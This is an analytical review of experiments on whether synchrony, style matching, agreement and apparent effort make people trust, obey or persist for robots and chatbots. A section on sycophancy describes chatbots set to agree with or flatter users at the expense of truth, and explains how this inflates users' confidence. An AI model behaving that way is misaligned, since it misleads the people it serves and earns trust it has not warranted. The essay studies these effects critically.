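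Afterwards, participants rated their trust on a seven-point questionnaire. Ratings averaged 4.6 for the synchronised rod, 3.9 for the swaying one and 3.6 for the random one, a large difference by the usual standards. The researchers then paid participants about $3 in five coins and invited them to put some into the device. As far as they knew, it might keep the coins or return up to three times as many. Participants staked an average of 2.8 coins with the synchronised rod, 2.4 with the swaying one and 2.5 with the random one. With 17 people in each group, differences this small could easily be chance. Many participants treated the game as gambling, so it may not have measured trust very well. The device always returned one coin more than it received, so no one lost money by playing.

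Synchrony may not explain the questionnaire result either. The researchers had told everyone to check how the installation reacted to their movements, but only the synchronised rod reacted. People may have rated it higher because it did what they had been told it would do. By far the largest difference was in how familiar people felt with the system (a median of 5, against 1 in both other groups), while their ratings of its reliability showed no clear difference. A fourth group, with a rod that responded clearly but out of time, would have helped separate the effects of synchrony and responsiveness.

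Synchrony with other robots has not made people like them more. In one preregistered experiment, a humanoid robot lit up either at the rate of the participant's heartbeat or 20% more slowly. Participants whose heartbeat the robot matched did not like it more, follow its gaze more, or hesitate longer when they had to hit it with a mallet. However, they did not have to move in time with anything, so this was a weak test of acting together. In another experiment, people drew either in or out of synchrony with a robot. The synchronised group did not find the robot more likeable or ask it more questions when they were free to talk to it.

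Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, had people turn their heads in time with a small wheeled robot in one session and out of time with it in another, a week apart. Half of the participants led the movements and half followed. After the movements in each session, they shared a reaction-time task with the robot, decided how much of a sum between €2 and €20 to give it, and rated how much of a mind it had. Among the 53 people analysed, the joint Simon effect in the reaction-time task averaged 13 milliseconds after synchronised movement and 17 after unsynchronised movement, but the difference was not reliable. Participants gave the robot about 29% of the money in one case and 30% in the other, and their ratings did not reliably change.

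Because a small experiment can miss a real difference, Heijnen and colleagues also calculated how strongly their data supported synchrony having no effect. The odds were about four to one for the money and for the joint Simon effect, but only about two to one for the ratings. The experimenter knew which session was which, so any bias would probably have favoured synchrony.

Computer-generated partners have done better, at least when people take them for human. In *Synchronization can influence trust following virtual interaction* (2013), algorithms produced sounds that seemed to come from another person's movements. Participants who felt more synchronised with a partner scored higher on a measure of trust. But their success at the task predicted trust about as well, so they may have trusted partners with whom the task had gone smoothly. The actual timing of their movements was related to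 trust only when they were trying to synchronise. Rennung and Göritz, who class the trust measure as behaviour, calculate a large effect, but from only 38 people.

The participants in *GrooVR* knew their partner was not human. In the first experiment, 80 white participants followed a visual metronome and drummed to *Billie Jean* for three minutes opposite an avatar of their own gender and ethnicity. The avatar kept the beat about 95% of the time for half of them, and had an 80% chance of missing each beat for the rest. Participants with the accurate avatar felt more connected to it and felt more that they were on the same team.

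Participants then had £10 to divide with the avatar. Those who had drammed in synchrony gave £4.08 on average and the others gave £3.48, a difference that was not statistically reliable. As a test of trust, participants also chose between £4.50 and an undisclosed amount that the avatar had allocated to them. Twenty-five of the 40 in the synchronised group chose the undisclosed amount, as did 22 of the 40 in the other group. The experiment could have missed a real effect on generosity. If synchrony raised donations by 0.3 standard deviations, about the difference observed, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about a quarter of the time.

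A second experiment, also with 80 white participants, introduced the avatar as a Middle Eastern refugee. Synchrony again increased affiliation, and it also reduced the prejudice people expressed towards refugees. This time the groups differed in their choice between the two amounts, with 31 of 39 people in the synchronised group accepting the avatar's unknown allocation, compared with 22 of 39 in the other group. Donations did not differ (£5.08 and £5.26). Cross and colleagues suggest that synchrony affects behaviour more when it crosses a social boundary. That may be right, but one reliable result among four comparisons of behaviour is weak evidence. If synchrony had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 19% of the time.

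The results of both experiments also have a simpler possible explanation. The unsynchronised avatar drummed very badly, and people may prefer, and even trust, a partner that drums well. A better comparison would be an avatar that drummed as accurately as the synchronised one but to a different rhythm.

### Whether synchrony does this between people

The hypothesis behind the robot studies came from research on people, and that research is now in dispute. Rennung and Göritz combined 60 experiments that compared a synchronised group with a control group. They found an overall effect of 0.48 in Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. At that size, the average person in a synchronised group scored higher than about 68% of the control group. The effect was similar for attitudes such as liking and trust (0.49) and for behaviour such as helping and cooperation (0.45).

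The results differed depending on whether the experimenter was blinded. An experimenter counted as blinded if he or she did not know the hypothesis or which group a participant was in, or was not in the room.

| Experimenter | Effect on attitudes | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 0.31 (11 experiments) | 0.07 (9 experiments) |
| Not blinded | 0.60 (27 experiments) | 0.63 (17 experiments) |
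| Unclear | 0.29 (10 experiments) | 0.44 (9 experiments) |

An experimenter who expects the synchronised group to be helpful may treat them a little more warmly, and that warmth may make them more helpful. This is a particular problem for measures of behaviour, because many involve the experimenter directly. In one common test, the experimenter drops some pencils and sees who picks them up. Small experiments on behaviour also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished. Correcting for this reduces the overall effect on behaviour from 0.45 to 0.31.

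Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, argue that participants' expectations are also a problem. People who have just marched in step know that they have, and those who believe that marching together brings people closer may report feeling closer for that reason. A drug trial has the same weakness when every patient can tell whether they got the drug.

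To find out whether people hold such beliefs, Atwood and colleagues described a well-known experiment to 216 participants and asked how the people in it would feel. In that experiment, from *Synchrony and Cooperation* (Wiltermuth and Heath, 2009), small groups walked around a campus either in step or normally. The 216 participants predicted that walking in step would make people feel more connected, more trusting and more like a team, and correctly predicted that it would not make them happier. The predicted effects on attitudes did not reliably differ in size from the real ones, but this comparison is fairly weak because only 30 people took part in the original experiment.

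Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023) reply in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect* that people can also predict an effect because it is real. Most of us could predict that someone who has slept badly will be irritable, but that doesn't make the irritability a placebo effect. The researchers think people learn the connection between synchrony and prosociality in infancy, when their caregivers often match their movements. By 12 months, infants prefer partners who have moved in synchrony with them, but at nine months they do not. Some of these studies used puppets, which can't smile to encourage a baby as an experimenter might.

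They also cite experiments in which 14-month-olds were more helpful after someone had bounced them in time with an adult, although a different experimenter ran the helping test. This is the reply's best evidence for an effect on behaviour, since babies are unlikely to be acting on a theory about social bonding. But Rennung and Göritz's figures for two earlier infant experiments from the same research group are 0.09 and 0.57, neither distinguishable from zero. Atwood and colleagues cite another study that found no such benefit in preschool children.

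In a virtual-reality experiment in which neither the participants nor the experimenter knew who was in which group, people reported feeling closer to avatars that moved in time with them. Atwood and colleagues call the results mixed because only two of six measures showed the predicted effect. Tunçgenç and colleagues reply that closeness was the main measure and that the others were new and perhaps unreliable. Most participants did not believe that their virtual partners were real, so the closeness does not seem to have required a belief in a human partner.

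The effect on attitudes is probably real, at around 0.3, though expectations may account for some of it. It is still unclear whether synchrony changes behaviour. The average effect in the blinded experiments was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from −0.19 to 0.33, so a modest effect is possible. Three of those nine experiments come from a single paper by Schachner and Mehr, who later co-wrote the critique with Atwood. More blinded experiments from other laboratories would help, though the shared authorship is no reason to distrust these three.

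When someone uses a robot at home, any part of the effect that depends on an experimenter will disappear, but her own expectations will remain. If she feels closer to an exercise robot because she assumes that moving together creates a bond, the closeness is as real to her as if it came from blurred boundaries. However, it may fade if she stops believing in the bond, so an accurate explanation of the machine could help.

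### From synchrony to compliance

Two experiments by Scott Wiltermuth, described in Medical Xpress' *Is there a dark side to moving in sync?* (2012), come closest to showing that synchrony can be used to manipulate people. In one, 155 people in teams of three learned to move plastic cups in a set sequence, then had three minutes to memorise a list of cities, with a chance to win $50 if they scored in the top quarter. They then moved the cups to music, either in time with their teammates or out of time, while a control group just held theirs. Before the memory test, participants chose what the next group would hear during its cup exercise, and one option was 90 seconds of very loud static. In about half of the teams, one member was secretly working for the experimenter and urged the others to choose the static.

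Wiltermuth (2012), in *Synchronous activity boosts compliance with requests to aggress*, found that people who had moved in synchrony with this confederate were more likely to go along with the request. They also felt a stronger emotional connection with the confederate, and this connection statistically accounted for at least part of the effect.

The other experiment tested obedience to someone in charge. 89 people each walked with an experimenter, either in step, out of step or, in the control group, without instructions about their steps. An experimenter then gave them 30 seconds to funnel as many sow bugs as they could into what they believed was an extermination device. It did not kill the bugs. People who had walked in step with the experimenter who gave the order put in 54% more bugs than the control group and 38% more than those who had walked out of step.

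They also put in twice as many as people who had walked in step with a different experimenter, which suggests that synchrony increased obedience to a particular person, not obedience in general. But the twofold difference exaggerates the effect, because part of it comes from an unusually low number in the different-experimenter group. For every 100 bugs the control group put in, the first group put in 154 and the different-experimenter group put in only 77. The samples were also small, with 89 people split among four groups, or about 22 in each.

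Rennung and Göritz calculate an effect on compliance of 0.72 for the noise experiment and 0.62 for the bug experiment. Both estimates are fairly large but very imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.10 to 1.33 and 0.01 to 1.24, so the true effects could be substantial or close to nothing. Neither experiment was blinded. In the bug experiment, the person who gave the order had often just walked with the participant and so knew whether they had been in step. An experimenter who expected more obedience from participants who had walked in step might have given them the order more firmly.

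Rennung and Göritz's analysis includes five experiments on conformity, two of them Wiltermuth's. Two others had only 16 and 18 people and used synchronised touch, such as brush strokes on the cheek, instead of movement. One found an effect of 0.59 and the other −0.38. The only blinded experiment, with 55 people, found −0.12. Atwood and colleagues describe two attempts to repeat a synchrony exercise from Wiltermuth and Heath's earlier work, which may overlap with the blinded experiment. The experimenters in these attempts did not know which group participants were in, and neither attempt found more conformity. The attempts did not repeat the noise-blast or bug experiments, so they do not refute those results, but they make it unwise to assume that synchrony reliably makes people compliant.

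The 2019 review *How moving together binds us together* argues that moving together makes people more likely to adopt a group's ideology without thinking critically. Armies and political rallies make this seem plausible, but they also use uniforms, leaders, speeches and punishments, so it is hard to tell how much the shared movement contributes.

A robot would face an additional obstacle, because compliance in Wiltermuth's noise experiment was associated with a feeling of connection, which most of the robots described here did not reliably create. None of these robots asked people to harm anyone else. The closest case is the robot with the mallet, where the victim was the robot itself and synchrony made no difference. Moving in time with an exercise robot might make someone more likely to follow its later recommendation of an expensive supplement, but this is a guess based on two unblinded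 experiments with people.

Even if a robot did benefit from moving in synchrony with people, this might not be the best way for its designer to build goodwill. Rennung and Göritz found that synchrony was not reliably better at producing goodwill than other activities in which people interact, such as solving a puzzle or talking. Only four experiments made that comparison directly, so the finding is far from settled. If it also holds for robots, one that can't keep time with people could build just as much goodwill by talking with them.

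## Chatbots that match the user's way of speaking

When a user and a chatbot talk, either one can drift towards the other's wording, which is called linguistic alignment. Suppose a woman who is moving house types, "The sofa won't go through the door. What should I do?" The chatbot could reply, "Take the legs off the sofa, then stand it up," using her word "sofa", or it could give the same advice but write "couch". If she wrote "couch" from then on, she would have aligned with the chatbot.

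A user who starts to adopt a chatbot's wording is responding to it much as she would to a human partner. The concern is different when the chatbot adopts her wording, because this may lead her to trust it whether or not its advice is good.

### How to score a match

Many researchers set the topic aside and count function words such as "the", "and" and "not", which people choose with little thought. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, use nine categories: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers. The style-matching score for one category is

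1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the percentages of each person's words that belong to it. Three of the 20 words in the message about the sofa are articles, or 15%. In the first reply the figure is 2 in 10, or 20%, so the score is 1 − 5/35, or 0.86. In the second it is 1 in 20, or 5%, so the score is 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. The overall score is the average across the nine categories.

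Scores for short messages are erratic. A reply with no articles would score zero in that category, however well it otherwise fitted the user's style. The formula also gives the same score whichever person adapted, and two strangers writing ordinary English would score fairly well by chance. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) therefore uses a directional measure, which is the probability that a reply contains a feature when the previous message did, minus the probability that any reply contains it. If 50% of all replies contain a negation, but 60% of replies to messages with a negation do, the score is 0.10.

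### Users adapting to machines

*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews older experiments in which people copied more words from a partner they believed to be a computer than from one they believed to be a person. Typically, the partner names a picture with one of two acceptable words, such as "coach" instead of "bus", and researchers see whether the participant later uses the same word. People copied even more when a start-up screen presented the computer as basic rather than advanced, though the two systems behaved identically. They also copied children and non-native speakers more than native adults. Wu and Cai attribute this to speakers making more effort to be understood when they doubt their partner's command of the language.

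Users who closely match a machine's wording may do so because they have little confidence in it, not because they have formed a bond with it. For example, someone might type "coach" because she suspects the computer won't recognise "bus".

The explanation also predicts that the extra alignment should disappear with fluent language models, and the recent evidence mostly agrees. Blevins compared 5,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT with two collections of conversations between people. Higher scores mean more convergence towards the partner:

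| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

Users converged towards ChatGPT about as much as people converge towards each other. The exception was negations, where users converged more, at 0.081 compared with roughly zero in both human collections. The users had chosen to open ChatGPT, so knowing that their partner was a machine evidently did not stop them from converging. Blevins suggests that people align as usual with a system once it writes coherently enough.

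In a 2025 experiment on spoken dialogue that Wu and Cai cite, people reused their partner's grammar less when they believed the partner was artificial, though the same person played the partner in both cases. This reverses the older finding. Beliefs about the partner seem to affect whether people copy some features of language but not others. In three experiments, people picked up a partner's habit of adding unnecessary detail, such as writing "the blue square" when there was only one square, and did so equally whether they thought the partner was a computer or a human.

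People who talk together for long enough also settle on private names for things. Two friends assembling a bookcase may start with "the long flat piece with the holes" and end with "the holey one". *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people and language models each develop such conventions, but not with each other. A chatbot can therefore match a user's way of speaking without developing private names with them.

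*Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) reviews studies in which people shifted their pitch, loudness and speaking rate towards those of animated characters, social robots and virtual tutors. But people also have a special way of talking to devices. In recordings that Wu and Cai describe, adults drew out their utterances more for a voice assistant than for a human experimenter, and children raised their pitch. After a staged recognition failure, speakers raised their pitch further. A person who slows down for a slow-talking assistant may therefore be matching its pace or just trying to help it recognize the words.

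### Models adapting to users

ChatGPT converged towards its users about twice as strongly as they converged towards it on function words, and three times as strongly on nouns. The same asymmetry appeared in all eight languages that Blevins studied. The need to repeat words from a question when answering it doesn't fully explain the gap, because in the technical-support chats, the people giving help converged no more than the people asking for it. The ChatGPT logs come from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and newer models may behave differently.

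Blevins and colleagues had already found something similar in a more artificial setting. They took everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, had 16 open-weight models write one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onwards, and compared each reply with what the human had said at that point. In 79% of comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human had. However, some of the apparent matching on function words was spurious. Models without chatbot training rarely used quantifiers such as "some", so they counted as matching every message that contained none.

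Such scores can easily mislead. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) analysed the grammar of replies from the same 16 models at 1,901 points in the everyday dialogues. Replies from every model trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, shared more grammatical patterns with the previous message than the human replies did. But these models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to overlap. After Eberstadt allowed for this, the excess over humans disappeared, and the odds that an instruction-trained model would reuse a given pattern were about 40% lower than for its counterpart without that training.

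*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) studied AI agents that described abstract shapes to each other. It compared pairs that had talked with pseudo-pairs, made by matching speakers who had never talked to each other. Human pairs shared far more vocabulary when they had talked. Talking made much less difference for the agents, because they had mostly learned the same words in training.

When people match each other's way of speaking, it is some evidence of attention and goodwill, since people often adapt their speech for social reasons. But Blevins and colleagues think models match because training on documents with a consistent style teaches them to continue a text in the style it already has. A user would therefore be wrong to take a chatbot's familiar phrasing as a sign that it is on her side.

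### The Adaptation Paradox

It is less clear that matching earns trust. *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019) reported that people trusted an assistant more when it gave chatty answers to chatty questions and concise answers to concise ones. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019) also found that users trusted an agent more when it matched their conversational style, including their word choice and timing. Part of the benefit may be practical, since someone who asks a four-word question probably wants a short answer.

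*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports a different result from a preregistered experiment with a companion chatbot called Kagami. Brandt and Wang recruited 185 US adults and analysed data from 162, having lost most of the others to technical errors. Each person chatted with Kagami for ten minutes about whatever they liked.

Half of the participants used a static version of the chatbot, which was instructed to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal throughout. The other half used an adaptive version. Before each reply, software measured the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction, such as to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone. Participants did not know which version they had. Brandt and Wang also varied the chatbot's picture. A third of the participants saw no picture, a third picked one of seven cartoon animals,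 and a third described an animal for an image generator to draw.

People found the adaptive version less satisfying (*p* = 0.009), less humanlike (*p* = 0.022) and less personal (*p* = 0.046) than the static one. Trust was also lower, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). People even rated the adaptive version as less adaptive, at 3.74 out of 5 against 4.14 for the static one, which is the paradox in the paper's title.

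Brandt and Wang suggest that constant small changes of style made the chatbot seem incoherent, as though it kept breaking character. This is plausible but untested, because they did not vary stability of style on its own. The extra instructions may also have made the replies worse in some other way, especially since Kagami ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small model.

A more serious problem is that the adaptive version did not reliably match users' style better on average, although its matching scores held steadier over the conversation while the static version's declined. This would be expected if ordinary models already match their users without being told to. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether matching helps or hurts. It provides better evidence that rewriting a chatbot's style instructions at every turn is a bad way to please people, but even that evidence is moderate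 because the experiment had seven main outcomes. A strict correction for seven tests would require *p* below about 0.007, and none of the results for satisfaction, humanlikeness or personalisation meets that threshold.

People who designed their own animal avatar reported more rapport than people who picked a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5). Brandt and Wang attribute this to people valuing what they have helped to make. But people who designed an avatar did not report reliably more rapport than those who had no picture, so designing one may increase rapport, choosing from a gallery may reduce it, or both. The choice of picture had no reliable effect on trust.

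The experiment relied entirely on questionnaires after one short chat. Participants never had to decide whether to take Kagami's advice, so even a clear effect on trust would not have shown that anyone trusted it too much.

### Agreeing and flattering

A chatbot can match a user's style without agreeing with her. If she writes "driverless cars are a terrible idea lol", it could tell her casually that she is wrong, or agree with her in formal prose. The first reply would score higher on style matching, which doesn't measure opinions. Agreement also carries a risk that style matching does not, because it can change the information the user gets.

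Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of the truth. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied agreement and flattery separately. They had 224 American adults discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. They instructed the chatbot either to argue for whatever view the user expressed or to keep giving both sides. A separate instruction made its manner either full of praise or neutral and professional.

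Agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in what they read. Resistance, which combines these two reactions, averaged 2.09 with the agreeing chatbot and 2.75 with the balanced one. Sun and Wang estimate that this lower resistance raised trust in the chatbot's competence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Praise instead made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was associated with more trust in its competence and more emotional trust.

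Together, though, agreement and praise tended to undermine each other. The table gives average ratings of how authentic the chatbot seemed, out of 7:

| | Agreed with the user | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral manner | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang argue that people accept one pleasing signal at face value but start to suspect a tactic when they get two. One participant compared the flattering, agreeable version of the chatbot to a "yes man". Another used the neutral version, which was instructed to agree with whatever he said, but he thought it agreed because he was making good points and not because of its programming.

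That mistake is a clear case of unwarranted trust in the machine. Suppose a woman is 50% sure of an opinion and asks a friend who agrees with 80% of sound opinions and 30% of unsound ones. If he agrees, she should become 73% sure (0.40 divided by 0.55). A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives her no evidence, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats its agreement like her friend's, she ends up 23 percentage points too confident.

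The experiment does not show that this happened on any scale. Attitudes to driverless cars did not shift overall. Among people who began with a definite view, 73% of those who used the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of those who used the neutral, balanced one, but this comparison was exploratory. The effects on trust are also indirect. Sun and Wang measured resistance, authenticity and trust after the same conversation, so people may have found the chatbot authentic because they already trusted it. Praise reliably changed the effect of agreement on authenticity, but the differences within each row of the table are only about 1.7 and 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually require about two.

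Even so, the evidence that agreement affects trust is stronger than the evidence that style matching does. Sun and Wang succeeded in changing the chatbot's opinions and offer a plausible reason for the effect, whereas Brandt and Wang's attempt to vary style matching barely changed how closely the styles matched. A direct comparison would need one experiment that varied both, using a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. It would also need to record whether users noticed the sycophancy, because Blevins and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who detect it trust a model less, while those who miss it rely on the model too much.

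### Matched voices, "we" and "let's"

Voice assistants can also match how a user sounds. *Analysis and Utilization of Entrainment on Acoustic and Emotion Features* (2022), from researchers at Amazon Alexa and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports that a synthetic voice performed better when it adapted to the acoustic features of the user's speech. Adapting to the user's emotion brought no obvious improvement. Better performance does not necessarily mean greater trust, which Gálvez, Gravano and colleagues (2020) studied directly with conversational avatars in *An empirical study of the effect of acoustic-prosodic entrainment*. *Prosodic entrainment and trust in human-computer interaction* examined whether Slovak speakers would trust an avatar to give good advice. This research suggests that vocal matching can increase trust in an assistant, but that the effect depends, in ways that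 are hard to predict, on whether the voice matches pitch, volume or something else.

Research on people gives little reason to expect a simpler answer. In *Interpersonal coordination in communication*, Béres, Nagy and colleagues (2026) recorded the speech, gaze and head movements of pairs who solved a task by talking. Some kinds of coordination were associated with a better opinion of the partner, and others with a worse one.

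A chatbot can also claim a partnership outright by saying "we". *Chatbots language design* (2021) found that people preferred answers with "we" to answers with "I". But this "we" referred to an organisation and did not include the user, which makes a chatbot sound like one of a group of knowledgeable people. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that when chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user, Americans liked them less and trusted them less, both emotionally and as a source of information.

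*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that measured compliance with a robot. Participants worked with the robot online to carry a table out of a room. The job went better if the robot faced the door, because its sensors could then detect the exit. When the robot could add requests such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", every participant switched to its plan, compared with 60% when it could only turn the table its own way. Trust was about the same in both groups. A robot that announced "I think I know the best way of doing the task" was less successful, because many people doubted that it was telling the truth.

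The word "let's" may have contributed nothing to this. No group heard a plain "Rotate the table clockwise" for comparison. People may have found a spoken request easier to understand than a tug on the table. They were also right to comply, since the robot's plan was better.

The way the robot decided when to speak deserves more attention. Its software estimates how likely each person is to follow its movements and how likely she is to follow a spoken request. It updates both estimates as she responds, then chooses the action that should get the table out most efficiently. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed it to give way to people who seem unlikely to change course, because people in pilot studies lost trust in a robot that always insisted. The same method would work just as well for a plan that suited the robot's owner and not the person holding the other end of the table.

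## Playing a dull game with a hard-working robot

A robot carrying one end of a table needs a partner who will take its advice and won't put her end down halfway. A sense of commitment could keep her going. Researchers measure it by how long people persist with a tedious task. This comes closer to possible harm than the key-pressing experiments did, because a key press that comes nine milliseconds late harms nobody, but people who persist for a machine's sake lose time, and a company might profit from that.

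### What makes people feel committed

According to Michael and colleagues, a sense of commitment can arise whenever one person wants something and another person's contribution is crucial to it. Of the two factory workers who smoke together, Pam might stop bringing a lighter because Polly always has one. Pam then can't enjoy her break unless Polly turns up. On this account, Polly feels committed to the extent that her belief that Pam expects her motivates her to turn up.

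Anything that strengthens Pam's expectation, or makes Polly more aware of it, should therefore strengthen the feeling. Repetition, reliance and effort all do this. If Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to reach the balcony, Polly will probably feel worse about staying at her desk than if Pam only has to walk down the hall.

Close coordination may be another cue. In experiments Sarabi and colleagues describe, people watched videos of two individuals sharing a task. When the two coordinated closely, viewers thought they were more likely to resist temptation and carry on. But the viewers were judging other people, so the experiments don't show how long the viewers themselves would have carried on.

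Michael and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might act on such cues. One is that people prefer to meet expectations. In an experiment they cite, people could divide $10 with someone else however they liked, or take $9 and drop out of the game. Many took the $9 even though they could have kept all $10, and they seem to have paid a dollar to avoid disappointing someone. Not many did so when they knew that the other person was unaware of the game. The other reason is "goal slippage", in which people who recognise a goal start to pursue it without registering whose it is. For example, an airline passenger in an aisle seat may spring up as soon as someone approaches the window seat. Michael and colleagues knew of no direct evidence for goal slippage when they proposed it.

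With a machine, these explanations lead to different predictions. People can worry about disappointing a robot only if they treat it as having expectations. Goal slippage requires only a recognisable goal, so someone might move a chair for a robot vacuum cleaner without thinking it cares about the chair.

In *The Compass of Commitment*, Kaufmann, Fanghella and Michael (2025) consider what keeps people going once they feel committed. They describe a spectrum from gritted-teeth commitment to engaged commitment. A tired swimmer who concentrates on her breathing to ignore the urge to stop is gritting her teeth. It takes effort to hold her goal in mind and inhibit competing impulses. A musician too absorbed to notice the time is engaged, and she has little to resist because the task is rewarding enough that distractions lose their appeal. Most of the evidence the paper cites comes from studies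 of attention and self-control that did not examine commitment.

Someone who spends too long with a machine may be forcing herself to continue or may be absorbed, and the difference could matter. If she is forcing herself, she at least knows that she would rather stop, but if she is absorbed, stopping may not occur to her. We can't tell which it is from how long she stays.

### Twenty rounds of snake

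In 2019, Székely, Powell and colleagues tested whether people would persist longer for a robot that seemed to be working hard (*The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*). They used a two-player version of snake, a computer game in which players steer a snake around the screen to collect apples. The participant moved the snake left and right, and the partner moved it up and down.

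The researchers made the game dull on purpose. For the first ten seconds of each round, a new apple appeared as soon as the players had collected the last one. After that, each new apple appeared after a delay, which doubled every ten seconds and was more than half a minute long by the end of the first minute. The apples earned no points or money. Participants played 20 rounds and pressed a key to end each one when they decided to move on. Székely and colleagues took longer play as a sign of greater commitment.

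Before each round, the partner supposedly had to unlock the game by solving a captcha, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from bots. Participants watched stars appear on the screen as the partner made progress. Easy captchas had three characters and took 4 to 8 seconds, while hard ones had 12 characters and took 16 to 20 seconds.

The researchers told participants that their partner was the robot iCub, playing over the internet from a laboratory in Genoa. To make this convincing, they showed two videos of iCub practising, with keyboard clicks added afterwards. In fact, an algorithm steered the snake, with occasional deliberate mistakes, and the captcha display was an animation.

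The 26 people in the analysis played for an average of 83.5 seconds after hard captchas and 74.0 seconds after easy ones. These averages use each person's median time, because a few rounds lasted as long as 25 minutes. People gave up sooner in the second half of the session, but the effect of the captchas was about the same in both halves.

The effect size was 0.54, usually considered medium, but this compares the difference with how much that difference varied from person to person. Compared with the spread in people's playing times, 9.5 seconds is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used for their main test, people played about 12% longer after hard captchas, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 20%.

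The game came from a set of three experiments published in 2018 by Székely and Michael, in *Investing in Commitment*. In the first, participants met a person in the waiting area and believed they were playing with her. In the second, the researchers told them truthfully that their partner was an algorithm. In the third, participants solved the captchas themselves. Each row of the table comes from a different group of 26 people:

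| Supposed partner | After hard captchas | After easy captchas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCub (2019) | 83.5 s | 74.0 s | 9.5 s |
| A person (2018) | 85.5 s | 78.3 s | 7.2 s |
| An algorithm (2018) | 99.1 s | 98.1 s | 1.0 s |
| Participant solved the captchas (2018) | 82.7 s | 85.3 s | −2.6 s |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. An algorithm steered the snake in every case, but people persisted longer only when they believed a person or a robot was steering it. This fits the Tombatossals result, where describing the robot as passively controlled also removed the response.

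### Effort, waiting and who was left out

The iCub experiment differed from the earlier algorithm experiment in what participants believed about their partner, but it also differed in a few other ways, although Székely and colleagues write that belief was the only difference. The algorithm experiment recruited people in Budapest and the iCub experiment recruited them at Warwick, the captcha times were slightly different, and only the iCub group watched videos. No experiment randomly assigned people to either a supposed robot or a known algorithm.

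It is also uncertain whether the effects really differ. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the iCub and algorithm effects differ by about two standard errors, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the human and algorithm effects differ by about 1.6. The algorithm group played longest, whichever captcha they saw. This may be chance, since the groups were small, but it shows that people will play a dull game for a minute and a half without a hard-working partner.

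The results also leave out the most persistent people. The researchers excluded anyone who finished fewer than 16 rounds in the hour allowed, which removed six of the 32 people in the iCub experiment and 23 of the 101 in the three earlier ones. Excluding them was sensible because they had played too few rounds to give reliable averages, but people who can't stop playing a dull game are the ones a study of unwanted persistence most needs to include.

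A more basic problem is that hard captchas kept participants waiting about 12 seconds longer. People who have waited longer for a game may play it longer to make the wait worthwhile. In the algorithm experiment, the wait was just as long but made no difference, which is evidence against this explanation. The experiment in which participants solved the captchas themselves was meant to rule out a similar explanation, that people persist so that their earlier effort isn't wasted. That experiment is less convincing, because solving a 12-character captcha may also have tired people or put them off, which could have hidden the effect.

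The partner's effort is also hard to separate from the difficulty of the task. A round that takes a difficult captcha to unlock may seem more important. Székely, McEllin and colleagues acknowledge this in *True grit?* (2026), but point out that people who watched the same animations in another study rated the longer ones as more effortful. So people probably did see effort, but they inferred it from how long the captcha took. In a better test, every captcha would take 16 seconds, but the robot would spend that time either working or waiting for a slow connection.

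*True grit?* also tested whether a partner's effort makes people try harder to concentrate. Participants had to press the space bar for every digit they saw except 3. After mistakenly pressing it for a 3, people tend to slow down for the next few digits, apparently because they are refocusing. The researchers held sessions between seven and nine in the morning, when people are less alert and make more mistakes. They predicted that people would slow down more after a mistake if their partner had solved a hard captcha.

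The two planned tests did not support this (*p* = 0.29 and 0.36). Only 29 people remained after exclusions, fewer than the 37 needed, so the tests could have missed a real effect. An unplanned analysis of individual responses did find more slowing, and the paper's abstract presents this as the result. However, the effort effect explained only about 0.2% of the variation, and the analysis did not account for differences in how people reacted to the captchas, an omission that can make a result look more certain than it is. So it is still unclear how a partner's effort would keep people going.

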